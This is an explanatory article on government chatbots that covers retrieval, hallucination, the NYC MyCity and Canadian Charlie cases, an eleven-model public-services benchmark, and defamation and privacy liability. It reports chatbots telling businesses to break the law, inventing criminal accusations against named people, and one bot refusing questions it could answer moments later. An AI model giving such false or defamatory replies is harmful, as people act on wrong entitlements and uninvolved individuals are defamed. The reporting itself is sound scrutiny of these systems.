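# Human oversight and content guardrails for government chatbots

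## What a government chatbot is and why its mistakes matter

A government chatbot is a conversational program that a public body offers to the public or its own staff. Users type questions and get replies in everyday language. The early ones worked from a script. *Breaking into Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes how the team behind USA.gov, the American government's information site, built a chatbot called Sam by first drawing a flowchart of all the replies and the routes between them. Sam could fail to help, but it could only give replies that staff had written.

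The newer chatbots run on a large language model, a program that is trained on text and writes an answer piece by piece, choosing each piece by probability. Nobody writes the replies in advance. This lets the chatbot respond to questions that nobody foresaw, but it also causes most of the problems, because the user is often the first person to read the answer. Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS) formally launched one, GOV.UK Chat, in May 2026 with the post *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The US government followed in September with America.gov.

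### From question to answer

A parent in England might ask a government chatbot, "Can I get free childcare?" Under the official guidance, *Free Childcare for Working Parents*, the answer depends on the child's age and the parents' work, income and immigration status, none of which the question includes. A child aged nine months to four years can get 30 hours a week for 38 weeks of the year. To qualify, a parent aged 21 or over must expect to earn at least £2,643.68 before tax in the next three months, any partner must meet the same kind of test, and neither may expect an income above £100,000 in the tax year.

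A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, which may include outdated rules. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first finds relevant official pages, then gives them to the model with an instruction to answer only from them. To search by meaning, software splits the pages into passages and converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then converts the question in the same way and retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. GOV.UK Chat searches about 100,000 pages split into roughly 700,000 passages, according to the tool's official record, GDS's *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025).

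The software now combines the passages, the question and the system prompt into one long text for the model. The system prompt is the operator's standing instructions, which users normally can't see. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that in GOV.UK Chat these instructions tell the model to base its answers only on GOV.UK guidance. The text also includes earlier messages in the conversation, so *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) advises people to clear the chat before they change the subject. The user sees the model's answer with links to its source pages. A good answer to the childcare question would set out the conditions or ask for the missing facts. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the team added clarifying questions after some users of its web pilot got no answer.

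Retrieval bases the answer on official text, but the answer can still be wrong. On the childcare page, the £100,000 ceiling and the minimum earnings are under different headings. If the search fetches only the passage on minimum earnings, a couple earning £120,000 each may be told that they qualify, even though every sentence of the answer is faithful to the passage. The retrieved text can also be out of date. An earlier version of the guidance, *Get free childcare if you're working*, put the three-month minimum at £2,539. If that version were still in the index, a 30-year-old mother who expects to earn £2,600 over three months, which is below the current minimum, would be told that she earns enough. The answer would link to an official page that seems to confirm it.

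### Why answers vary, and why a fluent one can be false

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software draws one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. According to *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), at a temperature of zero the software should in theory always pick the most likely piece, so the same question should get the same answer.

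In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at that setting and got distinct outputs in about 24% of runs from one small model, GPT-4o mini, and about 9% from another, Llama 3.1 8B. The likely cause is rounding. Computers round the numbers they add, so the total can shift slightly when the order of the additions changes, and a cloud service may send the same question to different machines. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) offers these explanations for the instability of some leading models at temperature zero. When two candidate words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that word. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) warns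 that such differences compound over the turns of a conversation.

The 24% counts any change of wording, and most changes of wording are harmless. It does not measure changes in the stated entitlement, which are what a public body should worry about. In the same experiment, slightly altered prompts raised the share of distinct outputs to 57% and 27% for the two models. This probably matters more in real use than the random draw, because two parents in the same position seldom type the same sentence, and different sentences may fetch different passages.

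*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces some false answers to facts that follow no pattern in the training text. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. When asked for Kalai's birthday, and told to answer only if it knew, the model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The paper also derives a rough minimum for the error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

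Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but on this account the way most tests are marked discourages it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero, so developers who tune a model to such tests teach it to guess. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that developers also train models on human ratings, which causes further errors because raters prefer answers that agree with them. The best argument for giving the model the page that states an earnings threshold is that a figure such as £2,643.68 is more like a birthday than a spelling, since no pattern would let anyone work it out.

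*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on thousands of questions about British public services without giving them the relevant page. It scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how well its claims matched an expected answer drawn from GOV.UK. The typical answer was good, and ChatGPT 5.2 had a median score of 0.96. But its mean was only 0.81, which implies a minority of very poor answers, and the other models' scores were skewed in the same way. No model declined more than 1.4% of the questions in the plain version of the test. This is a problem for users, who get a confident reply whether the answer is good or poor. Another language model wrote the expected answers and a small one did the marking, so the exact scores deserve some caution.

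### Four uses, and what makes one high-stakes

Answering the public is only one way governments use these programs. When a member of the public asks a question, the person who reads the answer also bears its consequences, and she usually cannot tell a wrong figure from a right one.

A chatbot may instead advise the caseworker who decides on the parent's application. A trained caseworker may catch the chatbot's mistakes if he checks its answers. If he does not, one misstated rule can affect every application he handles, and the applicants will not see where the error came from. In *What is a chatbot, anyway?*, Bishop, Canellakis and Rucker draw on their work with American governments to warn that internal chatbots also risk decisions based on bad information.

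Staff also use chatbots to draft letters, reports and web pages, which they are supposed to check before release. Tom's Hardware's *UK government tells staff to stop thanking AI chatbots* describes draft guidance under which British civil servants should check the output, including for unfair treatment of particular groups, and are responsible for any content or decision that results.

A chatbot that handles transactions can submit a childcare application or change the address on a record, and a mistake can take effect before anyone has read what it wrote. Most of these abilities are still to come. Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* (2026) reports plans to let people enrol in Medicare and apply for passports through America.gov next year. The British roadmap page *GOV.UK app* promises new answering methods by March 2027, on an architecture to which GDS can add more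 "agentic" abilities over time. Moynihan, who writes about administrative burdens, separates the burden of learning about a service from the burden of complying with it, meaning the forms and the proof. Transactions are attractive because they could reduce the burden of complying, whereas a chatbot that only answers questions just makes it easier to learn about the service.

Whether any of these uses is high-stakes depends on the consequences of a mistake. A question is high-stakes when a wrong answer can make someone lose money, legal status, health, liberty or reputation. A wrong answer about an office's opening hours usually matters little, but it can make someone miss the deadline for an appeal. The childcare question concerns up to 1,140 hours of care a year. After a false "yes", a parent may accept a job and find out later that she must pay the nursery herself. A false "no" may do as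 much damage and is harder to detect, because the parent never applies, so nobody refuses her and no file records an error. Majithia and colleagues call such harms "likely invisible", and an operator who counts complaints will miss them.

### Four kinds of bad output

The examples below are invented. The first kind of bad output is wrong official guidance. For example, a student asks whether she may work after her visa expires, and the chatbot wrongly tells her that the law allows it for sixty days.

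A chatbot that makes a false and damaging statement about a person can harm someone other than the user. For example, a father might ask about a local nursery, and the chatbot might falsely tell him that the manager, whom it names, has a conviction for neglect. She may never learn what it told him.

A government chatbot can also produce offensive or dangerous content. For example, a man who writes that he has lost his benefit and cannot go on might get a joke about people who live off the state.

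The last kind of mistake is political partiality. For example, a user might ask why the free hours went up, and the chatbot might credit the wisdom of the governing party and call its opponents enemies of working families.

Checking an answer against official pages helps a lot with the visa case, and may catch the nursery case if the chatbot is not allowed to make statements that no official page supports. It helps much less with partiality, because a one-sided answer can consist entirely of true sentences from official pages, and a ministry's pages are not always neutral about the ministry.

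### What sets a public body apart

A shop's chatbot can make all of these mistakes, but they matter more when the state makes them, partly because its word carries authority. People treat what the tax office tells them about tax as the rule itself. GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes opening screens that tell users to check answers against the sources because of a "small, unavoidable risk of inaccuracy". The warning is honest, but it is hard to reconcile with the authority that a government logo gives the answers. To follow it, the parent would also have to work through the guidance herself, which is what she wanted to avoid by asking the chatbot.

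The user also often has no alternative. A customer who distrusts one bank's chatbot can try another bank, but only one authority decides on the childcare hours. Moynihan argues that if an official chatbot comes to look partisan, half the country will be less willing to use it and the next government will drop it.

A public body also owes people equal treatment and reasons for its decisions. Variable answers make it harder to treat people equally, since two parents with identical circumstances may come away believing different things about what the law allows them. Access also raises a question of equal treatment, because GOV.UK Chat currently requires a smartphone, although the website and helplines remain open to everyone. A refusal letter should state why the authority refused, so that the applicant can contest the decision. GDS records that its chatbot makes no decisions, so there is nothing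 to appeal. That describes the tool correctly but does little to help a parent who decided not to apply after reading a wrong answer.

### The case for having one

People also lose out when a chatbot says nothing, because helplines have queues and a website of 80,000 pages is hard to use unless you already know which page you need. The British government's press release *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026) makes this argument. It says that people can ask the chatbot questions in plain language at any hour, while some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day. Citing unnamed research, it adds that the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions. GDS measured an average of 10.7 seconds per answer and found that 73% of the app users it surveyed thought the tool useful. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since the survey drew only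 45 responses.

The same post gives an accuracy of 90%. In a national service, the remaining 10% affects many people. GDS counted more than 15,000 questions in the first weeks after a quiet release in March 2026. At 90% accuracy, about 1,500 answers would be below standard, or somewhat fewer, since the chatbot does not answer every question. If they resembled the inaccurate answers from the pilots, many would be incomplete rather than false.

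Bishop and colleagues think this is a bad trade-off. They find it hard to imagine a public-facing setting in which a government may give out inaccurate information, and they would rather use language models to help staff write clearer web pages. Clearer pages are surely worth having, partly because a chatbot that retrieves them will answer better. But Bishop and colleagues are comparing the chatbot with a source that makes no mistakes, and many people already use a worse one. Rees, in *UK tax authority plans digital ambassadors to counter AI misinformation* (2026), reports that wrong deadlines for value-added tax spread from one website to others and to social media, and then into AI-generated summaries, where they could have led businesses to incur penalties. In a survey he cites, about three in ten Britons had used AI tools for financial advice. A parent whom the official chatbot turns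 away may call the helpline in the morning, but she may also ask a general assistant the same question that night, and the CitizenQuery test suggests that it will almost certainly give her an answer.

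## What official chatbots have got wrong

An official chatbot ought to be a safer choice than a general assistant. Journalists and auditors have tested that assumption on two chatbots, one in New York and one in Canada. There is also evidence from the Open Data Institute in London on the language models that such chatbots can run on.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a pilot chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners follow the rules and avoid fines. The city built it on Microsoft's Azure AI services as part of MyCity, an overhaul of its online services, and promised owners "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages" (City of New York, 2023).

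The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024), reprinted in full in its *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026), appeared five months later. Reporters at The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology, had asked the chatbot questions a landlord or restaurant owner might ask. The article's first example is about housing vouchers, a public subsidy that helps poorer tenants pay their rent. A New York landlord may not turn tenants away because of where their income comes from, unless the building is small and the owner or the owner's family lives there. The chatbot wrongly said that landlords do not have to accept tenants with vouchers.

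The chatbot also told the reporters that employers could take their workers' tips, which is illegal, although employers may sometimes count tips towards the minimum wage. It said funeral homes could conceal their prices, which a federal regulator has outlawed. When Rosalind Black, housing director at a legal aid organisation, tested the chatbot, it told her that landlords could lock tenants out and charge any rent they liked. The reporters found similar errors when they asked in other languages.

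The chatbot answered that a restaurant could refuse cash because "there are no regulations in New York City that require businesses to accept cash", but the city council had passed such a law in 2020. Retrieval does little to prevent this kind of error. An official page can support a claim that a rule exists, but hardly any page lists the rules a city does not have. If the search misses the page with the rule, the model may answer that there is no rule when it should answer that it did not find one.

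The reporters chose their own questions, so the investigation doesn't measure how often the chatbot was wrong. It does show that serious errors were easy to find and that the chatbot made some of them consistently. One reporter once got the right answer about vouchers, but ten colleagues then asked the same question and all got the wrong answer. The city's technology office replied that the chatbot was a pilot, would improve and had "already provided thousands of people with timely, accurate answers".

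### Warnings, fixes and an audit

When the reporters tested the chatbot, its page described it as trained by the city to provide official business information. There was a small note that it might occasionally produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". Visitors were also advised to check answers against the links, but many answers had no links.

Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that in the following days the site carried a more prominent notice, which said that the chatbot was "a beta product" and that visitors should double-check everything and not treat its answers as legal or professional advice. This ruled out almost the only use business owners had for a tool that explained the city's regulations. The chatbot also contradicted the notice by telling a reporter who asked that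 she could use it for professional business advice.

The chatbot continued to give false answers. *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) reported tests by the Associated Press in which it suggested that an employer may fire a worker who complains about sexual harassment or does not disclose a pregnancy. It also said that a restaurant could serve cheese with rat bites after informing the customers. The answers about dismissal were more dangerous than the famous one about cheese because they sound like rules that might exist, while few restaurant owners would have acted on the cheese advice. Adams defended the decision to learn from users' complaints, saying, "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done."

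Over the next two years the city corrected some answers and, it seems, narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take. In March 2025 it widened the chatbot's content again to cover 311, the city's general information service. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes a largely different fault. The chatbot claimed to have no information on subjects including trash collection, business licences and cash assistance, and said it knew only about city government. When the auditors asked twice about a restaurant's trash, it gave this reply the first time and a detailed answer the second. It could not help with a summer programme for a "kid 5 year old" but gave plenty of information about one for a "5 year old kid". The auditors pointed out that this puts people with learning disabilities, or with English as a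 second language, at a disadvantage.

The technology office disputed the findings. It claimed that the chatbot was over 95% accurate every week, gave almost no invented answers, and drew negative feedback on only about 2.25% of responses. The auditors replied that the office had divided by the number of prompts it had recorded instead of the number of questions people had asked. Based on questions asked, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. The office had also left out answers it classed as having "room for improvement".

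The auditors and the office calculated different dissatisfaction rates from the same user feedback. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and gave 70 ratings, 50 of them negative. The auditors divided 50 by 70 and reported 71% dissatisfaction. Dividing 50 by 2,200 gives about 2%, which is roughly the office's figure. The auditors rightly rejected the office's method because it counts everyone who didn't leave a rating as satisfied. But people who rate an answer are probably more annoyed than the rest, so 71% is likely too high. Neither figure measures how often the answers were wrong, which would require someone who knows the rules to check a sample of them.

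The auditors recommended structured testing in which people deliberately try to make the chatbot fail. The office answered that it already did this and provided a one-page summary of a test from 2023. It also said it had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta, more than two years after launch.

The city ended the project to save money. Facing a $12 billion budget gap in January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), a member of his transition team had read the newsroom's reporting and suggested cutting the chatbot as a possible way to save money. By 4 February, 22 months after the first article, the city had taken it down. The notice on the page, as Vice quotes it, said the "beta test has ended" but did not tell people who had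 relied on the chatbot that some of its answers were wrong.

### Charlie and the human agents

The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays benefits, put a chatbot called Charlie on its website in February 2020. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) describes the version that auditors tested as a rule-based program, not a large language model. Its results show that a chatbot can fail without hallucinating, but they are not evidence about hallucination itself.

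Karen Hogan, the Auditor General of Canada, tested the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, Charlie, as part of an audit of the agency's call centres. Charlie answered two of six tax questions correctly, and its replies were short and gave little context, according to Particle.news' *Auditor General Rebukes CRA’s $18 Million ‘Charlie’ Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers*. Other publicly available AI tools answered five of the six correctly.

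The often-quoted 33% accuracy figure for Charlie comes from two right answers to only six questions. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 78%, so the figure is a weak estimate of how Charlie performed across the questions people asked it, even if the six were typical.

The evidence on human agents is much better. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) reports on 167 test calls made between February and May 2025, all with general questions that did not concern a particular taxpayer's account. The agents gave accurate answers 17% of the time on individual taxes, 56% on benefits and 54% on business taxes. Only about a third of the answers on benefits and business taxes were complete.

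CJME quotes Hogan as saying that Charlie was "a little more accurate than reaching an agent" with a question about personal taxes. That is fair for personal taxes, as far as six questions can show, but agents did clearly better than Charlie's 33% on the other two subjects. The comparison should also include the time it takes to get an answer. The auditors' calls lasted 50 minutes on average, including almost 33 minutes waiting for an agent. Just over 10 million of the more than 32 million calls in the 2024–25 fiscal year reached an agent, so for many Canadians an agent was not a practical alternative to Charlie.

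This does not make Charlie a good service. If a chatbot and a helpline both give wrong answers to most questions about personal taxes, switching people from one to the other mainly lowers the cost of giving wrong answers. A separate government document, reported in Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025), shows that most of the spending on Charlie, 13.67 million Canadian dollars, went on salaries, and another 3.21 million went on consultants. The total passed $18 million, or roughly a dollar for each of the more than 18 million questions people had asked Charlie by then.

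The Canada Revenue Agency accepted the audit's findings, though with what it called "nuances". Its briefing for parliament, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), announced that a generative chatbot would soon draw on more than 18,000 web pages instead of 6,000. It replaced the old Charlie in November 2025. According to Particle.news, the agency reported accuracy of around 90% in tests before release but had yet to confirm the figure in real use. New York's office also had a figure above 90%, which fell when auditors examined the denominator, so someone outside the agency should check the Canadian figure before anyone relies on it. Experts interviewed by CFJC Today thought it risky for the agency to turn to AI while its own staff struggled to give accurate information. They may be right, since a chatbot searching unclear guidance may fail as easily as a human agent.

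### The Open Data Institute's test of eleven models

In early 2026 the Open Data Institute, a non-profit that promotes open data, published the CitizenQuery test. The full collection contains more than 22,000 prompts, the figure cited in press coverage such as Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. However, most of the models answered 7,355 of the questions, and the four ChatGPT models answered a sample of 500.

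To build the collection, Majithia and colleagues copied 2,781 pages from GOV.UK and had a language model write questions and expected answers from them. The model wrote as invented people who differed in age, income, education and home nation, and it imitated how people ask for advice on public forums, mainly Reddit. Three reviewers checked a sample of 100 question-and-answer pairs. The tested models answered without looking anything up, so the results show how a model performs before retrieval is added for an official chatbot, and roughly what a person gets from a general assistant that does not search for information.

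The scoring compares claims. Software splits both the expected answer and the model's answer into single statements. Precision is the share of the model's statements that the expected answer supports. Recall is the number of supported statements divided by the number of facts expected, with a ceiling of 1. The two combine into one score:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer with few claims scores lower on recall, and one with unsupported claims scores lower on precision. The table shows the results of the plain test, in which the models saw no sample answers. "Extra claims" is the average number of statements beyond those in the expected answer.

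| Model | Mean score | Median score | Declined to answer | Extra claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.2% | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.7% | 8.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.0% | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.8% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.2% | 14.0 |
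| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.2% | 11.8 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.6% | 7.5 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.4% | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

Developers have since released newer models, so the ranking is already out of date. The pattern of behaviour is more likely to last, but confirming that would require running the test again.

The models rarely refused to answer, and the true refusal rates may be even lower than the table suggests. The program that detected refusals wrongly flagged about one valid answer in 150 (0.67%), which is as high as most of the rates it reported. Only Kimi K2 Instruct had a clearly higher rate. The Open Data Institute concludes that "no advice is better than bad advice" on such questions, which is persuasive where a mistake could do serious harm. But in 2025 New York's chatbot refused questions about trash collection that it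 could answer a moment later, so a higher refusal rate helps only if the model refuses the right questions.

Long answers cause a different problem, because a user may miss the one condition that applies to her among 17 extra claims. Extra claims should have lowered a model's score, but it is unclear whether they did. Suppose the expected answer has 8 facts and the model makes 25 claims, 8 of which match. Precision is 0.32, recall is 1 and the score is 0.48. Claude 4.5 Haiku averaged about that many extra claims and still got the highest mean score. Either most of its extra claims repeated expected facts in other words, or the small model that marked the answers accepted claims that the expected answer did not contain. The researchers found close agreement between samples of the marking and human judgement, but long answers may still have scored too high.

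In a second round, the Open Data Institute showed each model three sample questions with answers. Six models then made fewer claims per answer, and five of those six scored lower. The institute infers that models that have to be brief do not prioritise government information. But some of the drops were tiny, and the largest was from 0.84 to 0.80, for Llama 3.1 8B. If the marking favours long answers, a shorter one could lose points without being any less accurate. An operator who wants short answers should test them on its own service before ruling them out.

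Llama 3.1 8B is roughly a ninth the size of Llama 3.3 70B but scored almost the same, and both had higher mean scores than any of the ChatGPT models. The institute argues from this that governments should not assume they need the largest model and should not sign long contracts with one supplier. The advice about contracts seems sound, but the comparison is less reliable because Llama 3.1 8B also marked the answers and may have favoured those like its own. The ChatGPT models had higher medians, so their typical answer was better, but more of their answers failed badly. For a public body, those failures probably matter more than a few hundredths on the median.

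The study tested models, not a service, so there was no operator to defend the answers. It came out just after the British government announced partnerships with Meta and Anthropic to build assistants for public services.

### Exceptions, owners and outsiders

Many of the worst answers in these cases came close to a sensible general rule. Businesses can usually set their own terms of payment, and landlords can usually choose their tenants, but New York does not let businesses refuse cash or landlords reject tenants for using housing vouchers. In British examples from the Open Data Institute, Qwen3 32B told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available. It also gave a small charity the standard tax deadline without asking for its legal form, which determines what return is due and when.

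Such a mistake barely lowers a score based on the share of claims that are correct. If an answer about the maternity grant made nine correct statements about how to apply and one false statement that Scottish residents qualify, its precision would be 0.9, but the nine correct statements would be useless to a woman in Glasgow, who doesn't qualify. The gap between accurate and complete answers in the Canadian calls suggests that human agents are prone to the same fault.

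It is also unclear who in New York was responsible for the chatbot's accuracy. The Department of Small Business Services helped launch it, the technology office ran it and Microsoft supplied the AI service, but the Comptroller's audit names no one person responsible for its answers being right. The city council has since required a new office to assess such tools, take complaints from the public and arrange corrections. The office was due by June 2026, and the budget included $1.4 million for six staff, but in July City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign that it existed. In Canada, the agency's responsibility was clear, but accuracy made up less than 9% of a call agent's performance score.

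Outsiders found most of what the public knows about these errors. New York's office reviewed its chatbot every week and caught some faults, including wrong answers. But its August 2025 report recorded no inconsistent responses, while the auditors found some by asking the same question twice. User feedback could not make up for what the reviews missed, because a landlord who reads that he may refuse vouchers has no reason to complain, and the tenant he turns away never sees the conversation.

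## Who answers for a false or defamatory reply

A landlord who turned a tenant away on the advice of New York's chatbot would still have broken the law. One legal question is whether he could make the city cover his fine. Another is who is liable when a chatbot makes a false and damaging claim about a person, who may not know about it. The recent rulings on generated text concern companies, so the answers for governments come mostly from older law.

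### The elements of defamation

In the United States, a person who sues for defamation must generally show a false statement of fact that identifies her and damages her reputation, its publication to someone else, fault on the publisher's part, and harm. In the invented case of the nursery manager, a chatbot falsely told a father that she had a conviction for neglect. That is a statement of fact, and the chatbot named her. Its private reply to the father counts as publication, because only one person other than the subject has to receive the statement. Harm is also fairly easy to establish, since courts presume it for some kinds of accusation, including serious crimes.

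Fault is harder, because a program has no state of mind, so courts must look at the people who built or run it. A private individual such as the manager generally has to show negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would. A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, ill will is not required. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the Delaware judge Meghan Adams explains that a plaintiff who sues an organisation must prove actual malice by the people in it who were responsible for the publication. That would be difficult in a case like New York's, where the Comptroller's audit named no single person responsible for the answers.

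### American cases on generated text

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. It falsely replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia court dismissed his claim in May 2025. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, sets out the court's reasons. Riehl could not have taken the reply as fact, because he knew that ChatGPT invented things, had seen its warnings and realised within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Walters had no evidence of negligence, and OpenAI's expert testified without contradiction that the company led the industry in trying to prevent such errors. Walters also conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

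*When ChatGPT Lies*, a law-firm commentary on Mondaq, treats the disclaimer as the reason the reply had no defamatory meaning. But the court wrote about "a reasonable user like Riehl", who had unusual knowledge. A father who has never used a chatbot and reads the reply under a government logo is a different kind of reader. A public body might also find it harder to show that it took enough care. Goldman points out that the court judged OpenAI against an industry standard that OpenAI more or less sets, which may put smaller operators at a disadvantage. New York's technology office, with its one-page test summary, would struggle to show that its efforts were industry-leading.

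Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger case than Walters because it is probably not a public figure and can point to lost business. Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, said the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales. He had sued four solar-lending companies, but not Wolf River. The company wants between $110 million and $210 million in damages and says one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract. Google denies the allegations. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to the Minnesota courts because Google had missed a deadline, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports. The ruling did not address whether the summary was defamatory.

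The Wolf River case matters for government chatbots because Google's AI overview cited an official source, a news release from the attorney general's office, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false information in AI summary* (2025). A chatbot that searches only official pages will still find many that name people, such as enforcement notices and inspection reports, and it may attach a true accusation to the wrong person. Filters for statements about named people are meant to reduce this risk.

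A chatbot may also exaggerate an accusation against the right person. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) describes two lawsuits brought by the businessman Sergii Grybniak, which it counts as the eighth and ninth American claims over generated text. A court had found that he sold securities without registering them, and he settled the rest of the case without admitting fraud. He claims that AI products from Google and X misreported this as a court finding of fraud. The products had real documents to work from, as a government chatbot usually does.

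Robby Starbuck, an American activist, has got further in court than any other plaintiff in these reports. He sued Google over 22 outputs from August to October 2025, including one stating that he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Google does not contend that any of them is true. In July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss the suit. At that stage a Delaware court asks only whether a claim could possibly succeed, so the ruling is weaker than the headlines suggest. Adams even let Starbuck rely on the chatbot's own statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. A language model normally has no access to such a count, and the figure may well prove unfounded once the parties exchange evidence. Adams also did not have to decide whether generated text can be defamatory, because Google had accepted, for this motion only, that it can.

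Starbuck says that he sent two notices to Google's legal department before any of the 22 outputs appeared. If he can prove that the responsible staff knew of the false statements and did nothing, he will have evidence of actual malice, which Walters never had. A complaint from the person concerned therefore changes an operator's legal position. Starbuck had earlier brought a similar suit against Meta. Particle News' *Robby Starbuck sues Google alleging AI defamed him with fabricated crimes* reports that he settled it in August 2025, so the case produced no ruling on the law.

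### A German ruling and the duty of accuracy

On 28 May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich went further and prohibited Google from repeating claims in its AI Overviews that linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. The overviews had apparently mixed the publishers up with other companies. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026), the court treated the overview as Google's own statement because the text judged the results in its own words and made claims that no linked page contained. The judges rejected Google's argument that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* reports that each breach of the order can bring a fine of up to €250,000. The ruling was not final when Connor reported it for Deutsche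 Welle, and Google said it would appeal.

A government chatbot that writes its own summary and links to sources closely resembles the overview. If other courts follow the Munich ruling, links that help readers find mistakes will not excuse the operator. American law may treat companies similarly. Section 230, a federal statute, protects online services from liability for what other people post, but The Volokh Conspiracy argues that it would not cover accusations that a company's own program writes.

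Data protection law offers a different route. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself, it invented a story that he had murdered two of his children and tried to kill the third. Defamation law would do little for him unless he could show that someone else had received the story. noyb's *Complaint* (2025), which the Vienna privacy group filed with Norway's regulator on his behalf, relies instead on Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation, which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. The rule doesn't depend on damage to reputation. noyb wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model. Ireland's regulator has since taken the lead, and noyb lists the case as pending more than 18 months after it filed.

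In May 2026, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) set out findings under federal and provincial privacy law. According to Daily Sabah's *Canadian probe finds ChatGPT maker OpenAI violated privacy laws*, these included factual inaccuracies about individuals and obstacles for Canadians who wanted to correct or delete their data. The federal commissioner called the complaint well-founded, but considered it conditionally resolved because OpenAI had promised changes.

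The European rule binds public authorities as well as companies, although each member state decides whether its regulator may fine public authorities. The nursery manager could demand a correction without proving that anyone had been careless, but it is less clear what a correction would involve. Staff can change a database entry, but a model may generate the accusation again from patterns it learned in training. An operator can block the statement or remove a misleading page from the index, either of which is easier than changing the model.

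### When the state is the speaker

A person can sue the American federal government only where Congress has consented. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows suits over many careless acts by federal employees, but one provision, 28 U.S.C. 2680(h), excludes claims arising out of libel, slander and misrepresentation. If America.gov falsely told a father that the nursery manager had a conviction, she could not get damages from the United States under the act, however careless the operator had been. The same provision blocks most claims for wrong advice, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Neustadt* (1961) that "misrepresentation" includes careless misstatements as well as deliberate ones.

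She also could not sue the official who ran the chatbot. Since 1988, people harmed by a federal employee's negligence at work have been able to sue only the United States, not the employee. In *United States v. Smith* (1991), the Supreme Court applied this rule even when an exception bars the claim against the government. The Constitution would not give her a remedy either. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police had circulated a man's photograph on a list of active shoplifters, and the Court held that damage to reputation alone does not deprive a person of liberty or property.

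The act does not cover independent contractors, so the company that supplies the model might be the only party left to sue. The manager would then have the same trouble proving fault as Walters did, and the supplier might argue that it had followed the government's instructions. She might do better suing a state or city, whose immunity depends on state law.

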